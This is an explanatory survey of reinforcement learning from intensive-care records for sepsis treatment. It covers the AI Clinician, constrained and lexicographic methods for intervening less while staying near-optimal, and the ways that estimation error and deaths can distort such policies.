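# Learning treatment policies from past intensive care records: fewer interventions, near-optimal outcomes and the risks of deployment

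## Intensive care records and reinforcement learning

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for people whose organs are failing or might soon fail. Staff watch each patient closely and adjust treatment many times a day, and the hospital's computers record much of what they measure and do. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Applied to these records, it can produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns a treatment, or no treatment, to each state a patient may be in. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies of this kind from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug doses. Most such studies are meant to find the policy with the best expected outcome. In a variant, the policy must also intervene as rarely as possible while giving up little of the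 expected benefit. An intervention here is an action done to the patient, such as starting a drug, changing a dose or drawing blood.

### What the records hold

Much of the research uses two families of public databases. The first comes from a single Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 intensive care stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012. The median stay lasted 2.1 days, but the average hospital admission produced 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor database, which covers 94,458 stays between 2008 and 2022. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the second family, which contains 200,859 stays from 208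 hospitals across the United States.

The entries that matter most for treatment are vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen), laboratory tests, drug doses and ventilator settings. They arrive on different schedules. In eICU, the bedside monitor reads heart rate every minute, and the database keeps the median for each five-minute period. Nurses usually fill in their charts hourly. A laboratory value exists only if a clinician ordered the test and somebody drew the blood. Some charted items have two timestamps, one for when the measurement was relevant and one for when a nurse verified it.

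The schedule of measurements also differs from patient to patient. Fewer than a quarter of the eICU stays include blood pressure from a catheter inside an artery. Under 1% include the pressure inside the skull, but the patients who have a skull monitor average about 1,600 readings from it. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, plot the stay of one patient after a cardiac arrest. The temperature readings are concentrated in the first part of the stay, because staff were controlling the patient's temperature then. They call routine clinical data "often sporadic and noisy", which is fair, since nobody collected these numbers for research.

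### Sepsis and three treatments

Researchers in this field study sepsis more than any other condition. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) attributes 11 million deaths a year to it, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Blood pressure often falls, and if it falls far enough, the organs don't get the blood they need.

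Intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions, refill the circulation. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while too much leaks into the lungs and other tissues. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose panel writes the main international guideline, suggests giving patients whose organs are short of blood at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kg. After that, the panel accepts giving fluid either generously or sparingly, depending on the patient.

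A vasopressor raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice. If the dose is too low, blood pressure stays too low, while too high a dose can narrow the vessels enough to cut off blood to the fingers or the gut, and the heart may beat irregularly. The guideline recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat), rather than a higher one.

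In mechanical ventilation, a machine pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Too little support deprives the body of oxygen. Large breaths and high pressures injure the lungs, so the guideline recommends limiting both for patients with severe lung injury. Liu and colleagues report higher mortality when staff take patients off the machine too early or leave them on it too long.

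### One patient, three decisions

Take an invented patient, a woman of 60 with pneumonia and sepsis, whose doctors review her fluids and vasopressors every four hours.

At noon her mean arterial pressure is 55 and her lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, is high. This description is the *state*, $s_1$. The doctors give a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and that choice is the *action*, $a_1$. At four o'clock the pressure has reached only 60 ($s_2$), so they start norepinephrine at a low dose ($a_2$). By eight the pressure is 67 and the lactate is falling ($s_3$), so they keep the dose the same and give no more fluid ($a_3$). Suppose for simplicity that this was the last decision and she survives.

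A *reward* is a number that scores what follows each action. The simplest scheme gives 0 along the way, +100 at the end for survival and −100 for death. The *return* adds up the rewards from a given decision onwards, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last decision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, her return at noon is $0 + 0.99 \times 0 + 0.99^2 \times 100 = 98.01$. If she had died, it would have been $-98.01$. A discount factor this close to 1 makes a late death count almost as heavily as an early one. A much lower factor would favour quick improvement over eventual survival.

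One return doesn't tell anyone much, since she might have been lucky. The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return for patients who are in state $s$, receive action $a$ and follow the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The way to calculate it is to work backwards. Say that 90% of patients in $s_3$ survive if the dose stays as it is, and 80% if the doctors stop the drug. The two Q-values are then $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 = 80$ and, by the same sum, 60. Now go back to four o'clock. Say that norepinephrine brings 70% of patients in $s_2$ to $s_3$ and the other 30% to a worse state, where the best available action has a Q-value of 20. No reward comes in between, so

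$$Q(s_2, \text{norepinephrine}) = 0.99 \times (0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20) \approx 61.4$$

If more fluid instead gives even odds of the two states, its Q-value is $0.99 \times (0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 20) = 49.5$, and norepinephrine is the better choice. The noon decision follows from the four o'clock values in the same way. Written for any state and action, this backward step is the Bellman equation, which Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give in this form:

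$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The star marks the best possible policy, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. States, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state includes everything in the patient's past that is relevant to what happens next.

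A program can learn these values for a board game by trial and error because losing hurts no one, but it can't test doses on the woman with pneumonia that way. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) names healthcare among the fields where it may be infeasible or unethical to collect data for every scenario. Learning therefore has to be offline, from records already collected. Those records reflect the behaviour policy, the mixture of decisions that clinicians actually made. The 70% and the 90% in the example would have to be estimated from past patients in similar states, and the estimate for a treatment is poor if few of those patients received it.

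### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy for real patients from past records. Its policy covers fluids and vasopressors. The researchers started from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III and used up to 72 hours of each, from a day before the estimated onset to two days after. They excluded patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn as futile, because decisions in those cases no longer aimed at survival.

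Komorowski and colleagues first converted the irregular records into regular time steps. They divided each stay into four-hour bins, which introduces errors of its own. In each bin they summarised 48 variables, averaging some (such as heart rate) and summing others (such as urine output). They filled missing values by carrying the last value forward for a limited time, then estimated the remaining gaps from similar records.

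They then used k-means++, a clustering algorithm, to sort the bins into 750 groups of similar condition. Each group became one state, and death and discharge were two more. For the actions, they divided each treatment into five levels: none, and four quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given. The top fluid level began at 530 mL per four hours and the top vasopressor level at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Combining the five levels of each treatment gave 25 possible actions.

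With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. The training set has 13,666 admissions with at most 18 bins each, so there are at most about 13 bins per pair on average, and some pairs have fewer because doctors don't choose all actions equally often. The team therefore ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times and let the policy choose only among actions that clinicians had taken fairly often. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurred.

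The reward was +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers found the best policy by *policy iteration*, which starts from a random policy and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of each state under it. It then switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. They built 500 models this way, each from a different clustering, and kept the one that looked safest on the 20% of MIMIC-III patients they had held back. The final test used 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, in the larger private collection from which the public eICU database was sampled. That collection didn't record 90-day survival, so they used death in hospital instead.

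In this test, the AI Clinician's decisions had a median estimated value of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. The authors concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They also wrote that the system, which had not been used to treat any patients, would need prospective trials. Other researchers have since criticised the method used for the comparison.

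The set-up was nevertheless widely adopted. Parts of it predate the 2018 paper. Raghu and colleagues, including Komorowski, had already used four-hour bins and 25 actions, but with a neural network instead of the 750 clusters and small extra rewards for improving organ function. A survey table in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) lists later sepsis studies, most of which use MIMIC-III with four-hour steps, including a public benchmark with 715 states and 25 actions. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects patients the same way as the 2018 paper. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) still uses MIMIC-III, four-hour steps and 25 actions. Some groups have changed part of the set-up. For example, *medR* (2026) keeps the 25 actions but uses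 MIMIC-IV and one-hour steps.

A shared template makes methods easier to compare, but a flaw in it affects many papers at once, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Bedside results have not been available to correct such flaws. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tabulates earlier ICU studies and lists many of them, on both ventilation and sepsis, as "retrospective evaluation only".

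### Why anyone would want fewer interventions

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient survives, with no penalty for giving fluid or norepinephrine. Policy iteration chooses the action with the highest Q-value, however small the margin. If starting a drug has a Q-value of 61.4 and not intervening has a Q-value of 61.3, the policy starts the drug.

Most doctors would hesitate there, partly because of side effects. Survival at 90 days reflects fatal harm but not other injuries, such as the loss of a finger caused by a vasopressor. Repeated blood tests can add to anaemia, and any catheter can introduce infection.

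Interventions also cost money and take staff time. WHO puts the average hospital cost of sepsis in high-income countries above US$32,000 per patient, though this covers the whole illness and doesn't measure how much a policy with fewer interventions would save. Each time an infusion rate changes, a nurse has to reset the pump and recheck the patient's blood pressure. A policy that changes doses every four hours for every patient on the ward could create a lot of work for gains too small to notice.

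The last reason, and probably the strongest, is that the benefit of many treatments is uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite a figure that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Raghu and colleagues note that vasopressors are common but few controlled trials have shown that they improve outcomes. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign rates the evidence behind many of its own recommendations as low or very low in certainty. In several places where it has somewhat better evidence, it favours less treatment: fewer blood transfusions, no artificial kidney without a definite need, and the lower blood pressure target. But for septic shock it recommends starting antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour.

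## What it means to treat less while staying near optimal

Anyone who wants fewer interventions has to say what to count and how much expected benefit to give up. Researchers have pursued three similar-sounding aims: giving fewer treatments, departing less from clinicians' practice, and finding a treatment that works after fewer attempts. A policy can do well on one and badly on another.

### Fewer treatments, fewer departures or fewer attempts

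Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, try to stay close to practice. Their policy gives each patient a probability of treatment, which depends on a weighted sum of nine measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and lactate. They first estimate the weights $b$ that best describe what clinicians did. Then they choose new weights $\beta$ that maximise

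$$V(\beta) - \lambda\,\lVert \beta - b \rVert_1$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, and the second term sums the absolute differences between the new weights and the old ones. $\lambda$ sets how heavily these differences are penalized. When $\lambda$ is large, most weights stay at the clinicians' values. "Sparsity" therefore refers to how few weights change, not how few patients get the drug. Changing fewer weights makes the policy easier to explain to a doctor.

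They tested the method on about 4,700 patients with low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The decision was whether to give vasopressors during a 15-minute period, and the reward was the mean arterial pressure at the end of it. Clinicians had tended to treat the patients with the lowest pressure. Without the penalty, the best policy treated everyone, as expected when the reward counts blood pressure and ignores side effects. With the penalty, the policy differed from practice only in the weight it gave to blood pressure, and the estimated average pressure rose from 57.5 to 59.9 mm Hg. Staying close to practice limited treatment here, but on a ward where doctors overtreat, the same penalty would preserve the overtreatment.

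*Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments* (Håkansson, Lindblom and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy for finding a good treatment in as few attempts as possible. The policy tries treatments one at a time and stops once there is only a small probability that an untried one would beat the best so far by more than a set margin. The researchers tested it on antibiotics for 1,362 intensive care patients whose bacteria had been tested in the laboratory against all six drugs in the study. The laboratory results show which drugs the bacteria were susceptible to, including drugs the patient never received, which medical records seldom show. The learned policy needed 1.26 attempts on average, compared with 1.38 for a model that imitated the doctors. The doctors' actual first choices were slightly better than the policy's, perhaps because the doctors had more information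 about each patient than the 12 yes-or-no variables the policy used.

An attempt here means starting a new drug, however long the patient takes it, so ten days of one antibiotic count as one attempt. The method also assumes that a treatment works equally well whenever the patient gets it and whatever came before. That is reasonable for antibiotics, since bacteria rarely become resistant within a single stay, but poor for fluids and vasopressors, whose effects depend on the patient's condition at the time and on earlier doses.

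### What counts as one intervention

Whether one plan gives fewer treatments than another depends on how a treatment is defined. The woman with pneumonia in the earlier example started norepinephrine at four in the afternoon. Suppose the nurses raise the rate twice, lower it three times and stop the drug at ten the next morning. An alternative plan gives her three two-hour infusions at a fixed rate, each in a different four-hour bin.

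| What is counted | One long infusion | Three short infusions |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 | 3 |
| Changes of rate, including starts and stops | 7 | 6 |
| Hours of infusion | 18 | 6 |
| Four-hour bins with any drug | 5 | 3 |

The short infusions amount to less treatment than the long one by every measure except the number of starts, which is lower for the long one. Hours of infusion are a fair guide to side effects, but the number of rate changes is a better guide to the nurses' workload.

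What counts as less treatment depends on how a study defines treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes each four-hour bin by the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, so ten minutes at a high dose looks the same as four hours at that dose. Its lowest fluid level runs from 0 to 100 mL, so even its "zero-intervention" policy may include a little fluid. In the blood pressure study by Weisenthal and colleagues, most patients were already on a vasopressor at the time of the decision, so not treating them meant stopping the drug. That would register as an intervention in a count of dose changes but not in a count of infusions.

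A policy can also recommend less of one treatment because it recommends more of another. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave but more vasopressor, a substitution that randomised trials have also examined. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version when they added a reward for short-term improvement. Mean recommended fluid fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and higher vasopressor doses became slightly more common for patients with sepsis but no shock, although overall vasopressor use fell.

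A sensible count therefore covers all treatments together and gives each action $a$ a weight $w(a)$. Starting a vasopressor might weigh 1, changing a rate 0.2, and changing nothing 0. No data set contains these weights, so clinicians and patients have to judge how burdensome each action is.

### A price, a limit or a set of acceptable actions

For simplicity, let the reward be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy is then the probability of survival, and $V^*$ is the highest value that any policy can reach. Dividing a difference on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100 by 200 converts it to this scale, ignoring the small effect of discounting. The AI Clinician's method would start a drug for a 0.1-point advantage, which is 0.0005 on this scale, or one extra survivor for every 2,000 patients treated.

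Let $N(\pi)$ be the expected weighted number of interventions over $H$ decisions:

$$N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} w(a_t)\right]$$

One way to keep it low is to charge a cost $c$ for each intervention:

$$\max_\pi \; V(\pi) - c\,N(\pi)$$

With $c = 0.005$, an intervention of weight 1 has to raise survival by half a percentage point to be worth giving, after allowing for any later interventions it causes or prevents. This is easy to compute because the penalty is subtracted from the reward at each step and the Bellman equation keeps its form. Choosing $c$ is harder, since few doctors could name the right number, and the same number can lead to a trivial loss of survival in one group of patients and a serious one in another.

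The alternative is to fix the acceptable loss and minimise the count:

$$\min_\pi \; N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \varepsilon$$

A hospital can discuss $\varepsilon$ directly because it is a number of lives. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which optimises one expected total while keeping others within limits. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cites Altman (1999) for this framework.

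A Lagrange multiplier links the two formulations. It is a number $\mu \ge 0$ that turns a broken limit into a charge:

$$L(\pi,\mu) = N(\pi) + \mu\left[V^* - \varepsilon - V(\pi)\right]$$

Because $V^*$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants, minimising $L$ for a fixed $\mu > 0$ is the same as maximising $V(\pi) - N(\pi)/\mu$, which is the penalised problem with $c = 1/\mu$. A stricter limit generally needs a larger $\mu$, and hence a smaller penalty $c$ per intervention. A researcher can solve the penalised problem for many values of $c$ and keep the largest one whose policy meets the limit.

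Suppose a generous policy uses 10 interventions and has a survival of 0.80, a middling one uses 6 with 0.79, and a sparing one uses 3 with 0.77. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on lost survival selects the middling policy, and so does any penalty per intervention between 0.0025 and about 0.0067. If the middling policy's survival is instead 0.78 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the limit still selects it, but no penalty does. The generous policy scores best when the penalty is below about 0.0043, and the sparing one scores best above that. Randomly assigning a third of patients to the generous policy and the rest to the sparing one would also give a survival of 0.78, with only 5.3 interventions on average, but few doctors would agree to choose treatment at random.

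Håkansson and colleagues prove a related result for their search problem, that a stopping rule can select a policy that no penalty per attempt would reproduce. In their example, one drug gives a result of 1 or 0.5 with equal odds, and a second always gives slightly more than 0.5. If the stopping rule tolerates a 50% chance that the untried drug is better, the quickest policy is to give the second drug and stop. Under a penalty per attempt, starting with the first drug scores higher whatever the size of the penalty, because its average result is 0.75.

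The limit on $V(\pi)$ also has a weakness, because it applies to an average. If the chance of survival falls by 40 percentage points for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, the average falls by only 0.02.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, set the limit in every state instead. Their policy $\Pi$ lists one or more acceptable actions for each state and leaves the choice to the doctor. They judge it by the worst choices that the doctor could make from the lists, now and later:

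$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q^{\Pi}(s',a')\right]$$

The worst-case value of a state, $V^{\Pi}(s)$, is the lowest $Q^{\Pi}$ among the actions on its list. It must be at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s)$ in every state, where $\zeta$ is the fraction of the best value that the policy may lose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use the same definition under the name "set-valued policy". They defend using a fraction on medical grounds, arguing that a fixed loss that hardly matters to a stable patient could be devastating for a very sick one. With $\zeta = 0.05$, a patient whose best chance of survival is 0.9 may lose up to 0.045, while one whose best chance is 0.2 may lose only 0.01.

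Both teams want to give doctors choice, for instance so that they can take side effects into account. The same idea yields a policy that treats less if it always takes the least invasive action on the list. With a fixed per-step slack $\delta$, the list and the choice are

$$A_\delta(s) = \left\{a : Q^*(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - \delta\right\}, \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\min_{a \in A_\delta(s)} w(a)$$

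The policy puts survival first, then chooses the least burdensome of the actions that are nearly as good for survival. Computer scientists call this kind of ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by the next. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) add slack to the ordering, so a policy may give up a little of the first goal to improve the second.

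The total loss depends heavily on whether slack applies to whole policies or to each action. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the total loss by keeping every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then optimising the next goal among those. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies slack to the Q-value of each action, as in the formula for $A_\delta(s)$. This limits only the loss at each decision, and those losses can add up.

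### How small losses add up

Suppose the policy $\pi$ always picks an action whose $Q^*$ is within $\delta$ of the best. Its loss in state $s$ splits into what it gives up now and what it gives up later:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \underbrace{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))}_{\text{at most } \delta} + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^*(s') - V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The last term is the same kind of loss with one decision fewer to go. Applying the equation again adds at most another $\delta$, and after $H$ decisions nothing remains, so

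$$\varepsilon \le H\delta$$

Tang and colleagues derive a bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss when rewards are discounted and there is no fixed end. With the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $100\delta$.

With the AI Clinician's 72 hours and four-hour steps, $H = 18$. A slack of $\delta = 0.02$, or two percentage points of survival, at each decision guarantees only that $\varepsilon \le 18 \times 0.02 = 0.36$. No hospital would call a policy near-optimal if it could lead to 36 more deaths per 100 patients. Guaranteeing $\varepsilon \le 0.02$ requires a slack of at most $0.02/18 \approx 0.0011$, or about one life in 900 at each decision.

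The real loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Unrolling the same equation without substituting $\delta$ shows that the loss is exactly the sum of the gaps $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, averaged over the patients the policy would treat. Many of these gaps are zero, because the best action is often also the least invasive one, and others are well below $\delta$. Some patients leave intensive care before the eighteenth decision, so they add fewer gaps to the sum. A policy that gives up 0.01 at four of 18 decisions and nothing at the rest loses 0.04 in total. A policy that makes fewer decisions, because its designers let it choose when to act, also has a smaller $H$.

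The bound can be exact in a medically plausible case. Suppose a patient has a survival probability of 0.80 if norepinephrine starts now, and each four-hour delay lowers that probability by 0.02. At noon, the Q-value of waiting is 0.78, because $Q^*$ assumes that she will get the drug at the next decision. The loss is within the slack and waiting is less invasive, so the policy waits. At four o'clock, the best attainable survival probability is 0.78 and the Q-value of waiting is 0.76, so the policy waits again. After 18 such decisions, she still has not had the drug, and her survival probability has fallen to 0.44.

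Tang and colleagues identify this flaw in lists built from $Q^*$ and instead use the Q-values of the policy itself. An action stays on the list only if $Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ accounts for the worst later choices that the lists permit. In the norepinephrine example, a comparable rule with a fixed total loss of 0.02 would never allow two delays in a row.

The definition is circular, since the lists depend on values that depend on the lists. If no state can occur twice, a program can resolve this by working backwards from the last decision. Otherwise there may be no solution, so Tang and colleagues suggest adding the time to the description of each state, which prevents states from recurring. Milani Fard and Pineau point out that the total limit also means two acceptable sets of lists may be unacceptable when combined, because an extra option in one state leaves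 less room under the limit for extra options in other states.

Tang and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulated grid, where a player has to reach a goal without falling into water. For values of $\zeta$ up to 0.04, lists built from the policy's own Q-values kept to the limit, while lists built from $Q^*$ broke it. They then tested 20,940 sepsis patients' records from MIMIC-III, with 750 states and 25 actions like the AI Clinician's. At $\zeta = 0.05$, half of the states had more than one acceptable action, and healthier states had more of them than sicker ones. Allowing this choice lowered the estimated value from 91.6 to 84.3 (8%) by one evaluation method and from 92.2 to 89.7 (just under 3%) by another.

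### When death lowers the count

A patient who dies receives no further treatment, so a policy can appear to treat less because more of its patients die. Suppose a policy intervenes at each of 18 decisions for as long as the patient is alive. If 10 patients in 100 die, each after six decisions, the average is 16.8 interventions per patient. If a mistake early in treatment raises the number of deaths to 30, the average falls to 14.4. That is 14% fewer interventions, although the policy still intervenes at every decision while a patient is alive.

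A penalty for each intervention can even make such a death score higher than survival. With $c = 0.06$, a patient who survives after 18 interventions contributes $1 - 18 \times 0.06 = -0.08$ to the objective, while one who dies at once without treatment contributes 0. A small limit on total loss rules this out if $V$ measures survival and is estimated accurately. If the reward is blood pressure or organ function, the limit may not prevent it.

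Counting interventions among survivors only doesn't solve the problem, because the policy affects who survives. Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, analyse this for a single decision to treat or not. They divide patients into those who would survive either way, those whom the treatment would save, those whom it would kill, and those who would die either way. An outcome such as later disability exists under both choices only for the first group. A policy can serve these patients well and still cause deaths among the others. Huang and Jiang therefore look for the policy with the best guaranteed outcome for the first group, while keeping survival at least as high as under a benchmark policy. Their method assumes that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They concede that this may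 not hold for risky treatments, so it is a doubtful assumption for vasopressors.

Deaths also distort the comparison with doctors. Some sequences in the records may have ended because the patient died before doctors found a drug that worked, so Håkansson and colleagues built the imitation model instead of just counting the antibiotics each patient had received. Ventilation trials often avoid the problem by counting the days a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with a score of zero for anyone who dies.

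### Near the estimated optimum

All these formulas use $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which nobody knows. A program has only estimates, and the slack applies to them. Suppose each estimated Q-value is within $\eta$ of the true one. The estimate for the best action may be too low by $\eta$ and the estimate for the chosen action too high by $\eta$, so an action that seems to be within $\delta$ of the best may really be $\delta + 2\eta$ below it. The bound on total loss becomes

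$$\varepsilon \le H(\delta + 2\eta)$$

With $\delta = 0.0011$ and an error of one percentage point, the guarantee over 18 decisions is only $\varepsilon \le 0.38$, and almost all of that bound comes from the error.

One percentage point is also optimistic. The AI Clinician's training data had at most about 13 bins per state-action pair on average. If 13 patients receive an action and 80% of such patients survive in the long run, the standard error of the observed survival rate is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/13} \approx 0.11$, a hundred times the slack of 0.0011. Reducing the standard error to the size of the slack would take about 130,000 patients for every pair. This is a rough guide, because the Bellman equation also uses what happened to other patients in later states, but it carries over the errors in those states too. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment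 Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon*, note that when the model for the Q-values is wrong, the errors from each stage accumulate backwards to the first decision.

Two actions can therefore look nearly equal either because they lead to similar outcomes or because the records hold too few patients to tell them apart. Milani Fard and Pineau draw this distinction and develop their method only for the first case. Liu and colleagues address the second by re-estimating the Q-values on many resampled versions of the data and accepting every action that is not significantly worse than the best one at 99% confidence. They label actions that never occur in the data separately. By this test, 69.9% of the clinicians' actions were suboptimal. The list of accepted actions suits a doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks. It is risky to apply a rule that always picks the least invasive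 action on the list, because with less data the list grows longer and is more likely to include doing nothing.

The errors are also systematic. Healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so when one state mixes them with sicker patients, the estimates favour too little treatment, as Liu and colleagues found. Even after they regrouped the states to reduce this bias, the estimated value of a policy that gave no vasopressors and almost no fluid did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' decisions. It would be reckless to conclude from this that intensive care could do without both treatments.

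Tang and colleagues found something similar at the level of single actions. In some states, very high doses of fluid and vasopressor counted as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The team, which included a critical care physician, suggests that these patients may have been so ill that the outcome was much the same either way. That may be right, but doctors usually give such doses only to the sickest patients, so the records contain little evidence about how these patients fare without treatment, and a rule that picks the least invasive of the near-equivalent actions would leave them untreated.

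## Learning when to act

The AI Clinician chooses a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor in every four-hour bin, whether or not the patient's condition has changed. Doing nothing is one of 25 actions, and the policy chooses it only when its estimated value is the highest, so needless treatment is likely whenever treatment makes little difference. Suppose that all 25 actions lead to the same outcome and that their estimated Q-values differ only through independent random errors of the same size. A policy that picks the highest estimate then treats the patient needlessly in 24 out of 25 bins on average, or about 17 out of 18. If doing nothing is the most common choice in the records, its estimate has the smallest random error, so it is even less likely to be the highest. Excluding rarely used actions, as Komorowski and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

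Shorter bins make the problem worse, because going from four-hour to one-hour steps turns 18 choices into 72. The usual objective does nothing to discourage frequent decisions. An extra chance to act can't lower the best expected outcome, since the policy could always leave treatment unchanged. A policy that sets its own timing, with no penalty for acting, will therefore tend to act as often as its designers allow.

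### A cost for each action

One remedy is to split each decision into two: whether to act, and then what to do. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, take this approach from impulse control, a branch of control theory that deals with costly actions, such as share trades that each incur a fee. In their method, LICRA, every action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $c(s,a) > 0$, and doing nothing (action 0) is free. The *intervention operator* $\mathcal{M}$ gives the value of acting now, paying the cost and following the best policy afterwards. In slightly simplified notation,

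$$\mathcal{M}V(s) = \max_{a \neq 0}\left\{ r(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right] \right\}$$

The value of waiting is

$$W(s) = r(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,0\right]$$

and the value of the state is the larger of the two, $V(s) = \max\{\mathcal{M}V(s),\, W(s)\}$. The policy acts when $\mathcal{M}V(s) \ge W(s)$, that is, when the best action's value minus its cost is at least the value of waiting. This is the penalised objective from the previous section, written one decision at a time. The value of waiting includes the chance to act later.

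Suppose a patient's blood pressure is borderline at four o'clock, and the reward is survival, with no discounting. If norepinephrine starts now, her chance of survival is 0.800. If the doctors wait, there is a 60% chance that her pressure recovers without the drug, and her chance of survival is then 0.810. If her pressure falls instead, her chance is 0.780 if the drug starts at eight o'clock and 0.700 if she is left untreated. With no penalty for giving the drug, waiting gives her a chance of $0.6 \times 0.810 + 0.4 \times 0.780 = 0.798$. This is below 0.800, so the policy starts the drug at once.

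Now each start carries a penalty of 0.005. Acting at four o'clock is worth $0.800 - 0.005 = 0.795$. At eight o'clock the drug would be worth 0.775 to a patient whose pressure has fallen, still far more than 0.700, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 0.810 + 0.4 \times 0.775 = 0.796$. The policy therefore waits, and starts the drug at eight only if the pressure has fallen. This lowers survival by 0.002, or one life in 500, and means that 40% of such patients start the drug instead of all of them.

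Waiting scores only 0.001 higher here. The standard error calculated earlier for a typical state and action in the AI Clinician's data was about 0.11, so with real records a comparison this close would be decided by chance. A larger penalty for treating would rule out more treatments that only look better by chance, but also more that work.

LICRA trains one policy to decide whether to act and another to choose the action. This helps most when doses vary continuously, because an ordinary algorithm then has to learn to pick exactly zero from a whole range of doses, separately for each state where waiting is best. To cap the total number of actions, LICRA includes in the state how many are left and imposes a large penalty for exceeding the cap. Mguni and colleagues proved that a simple version of the method converges to the best policy. They tested it on a share portfolio, a simulated motorway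 and a simulated lunar lander that was penalised for each use of its engines. On the lander, one version scored 98 on average, compared with 61 for a standard algorithm. In a modified driving test, as the penalty per action rose, the policy reserved its accelerations for the stretches where driving too slowly was penalised most heavily.

None of these tests is medical, and in all of them the program could try both acting and waiting. Hospital records often don't even show that somebody decided to wait. For example, a chart may show that a nurse raised an infusion rate at 14:10, but it seldom shows whether a doctor looked at the patient at 15:00 and chose to leave the rate alone or was busy elsewhere.

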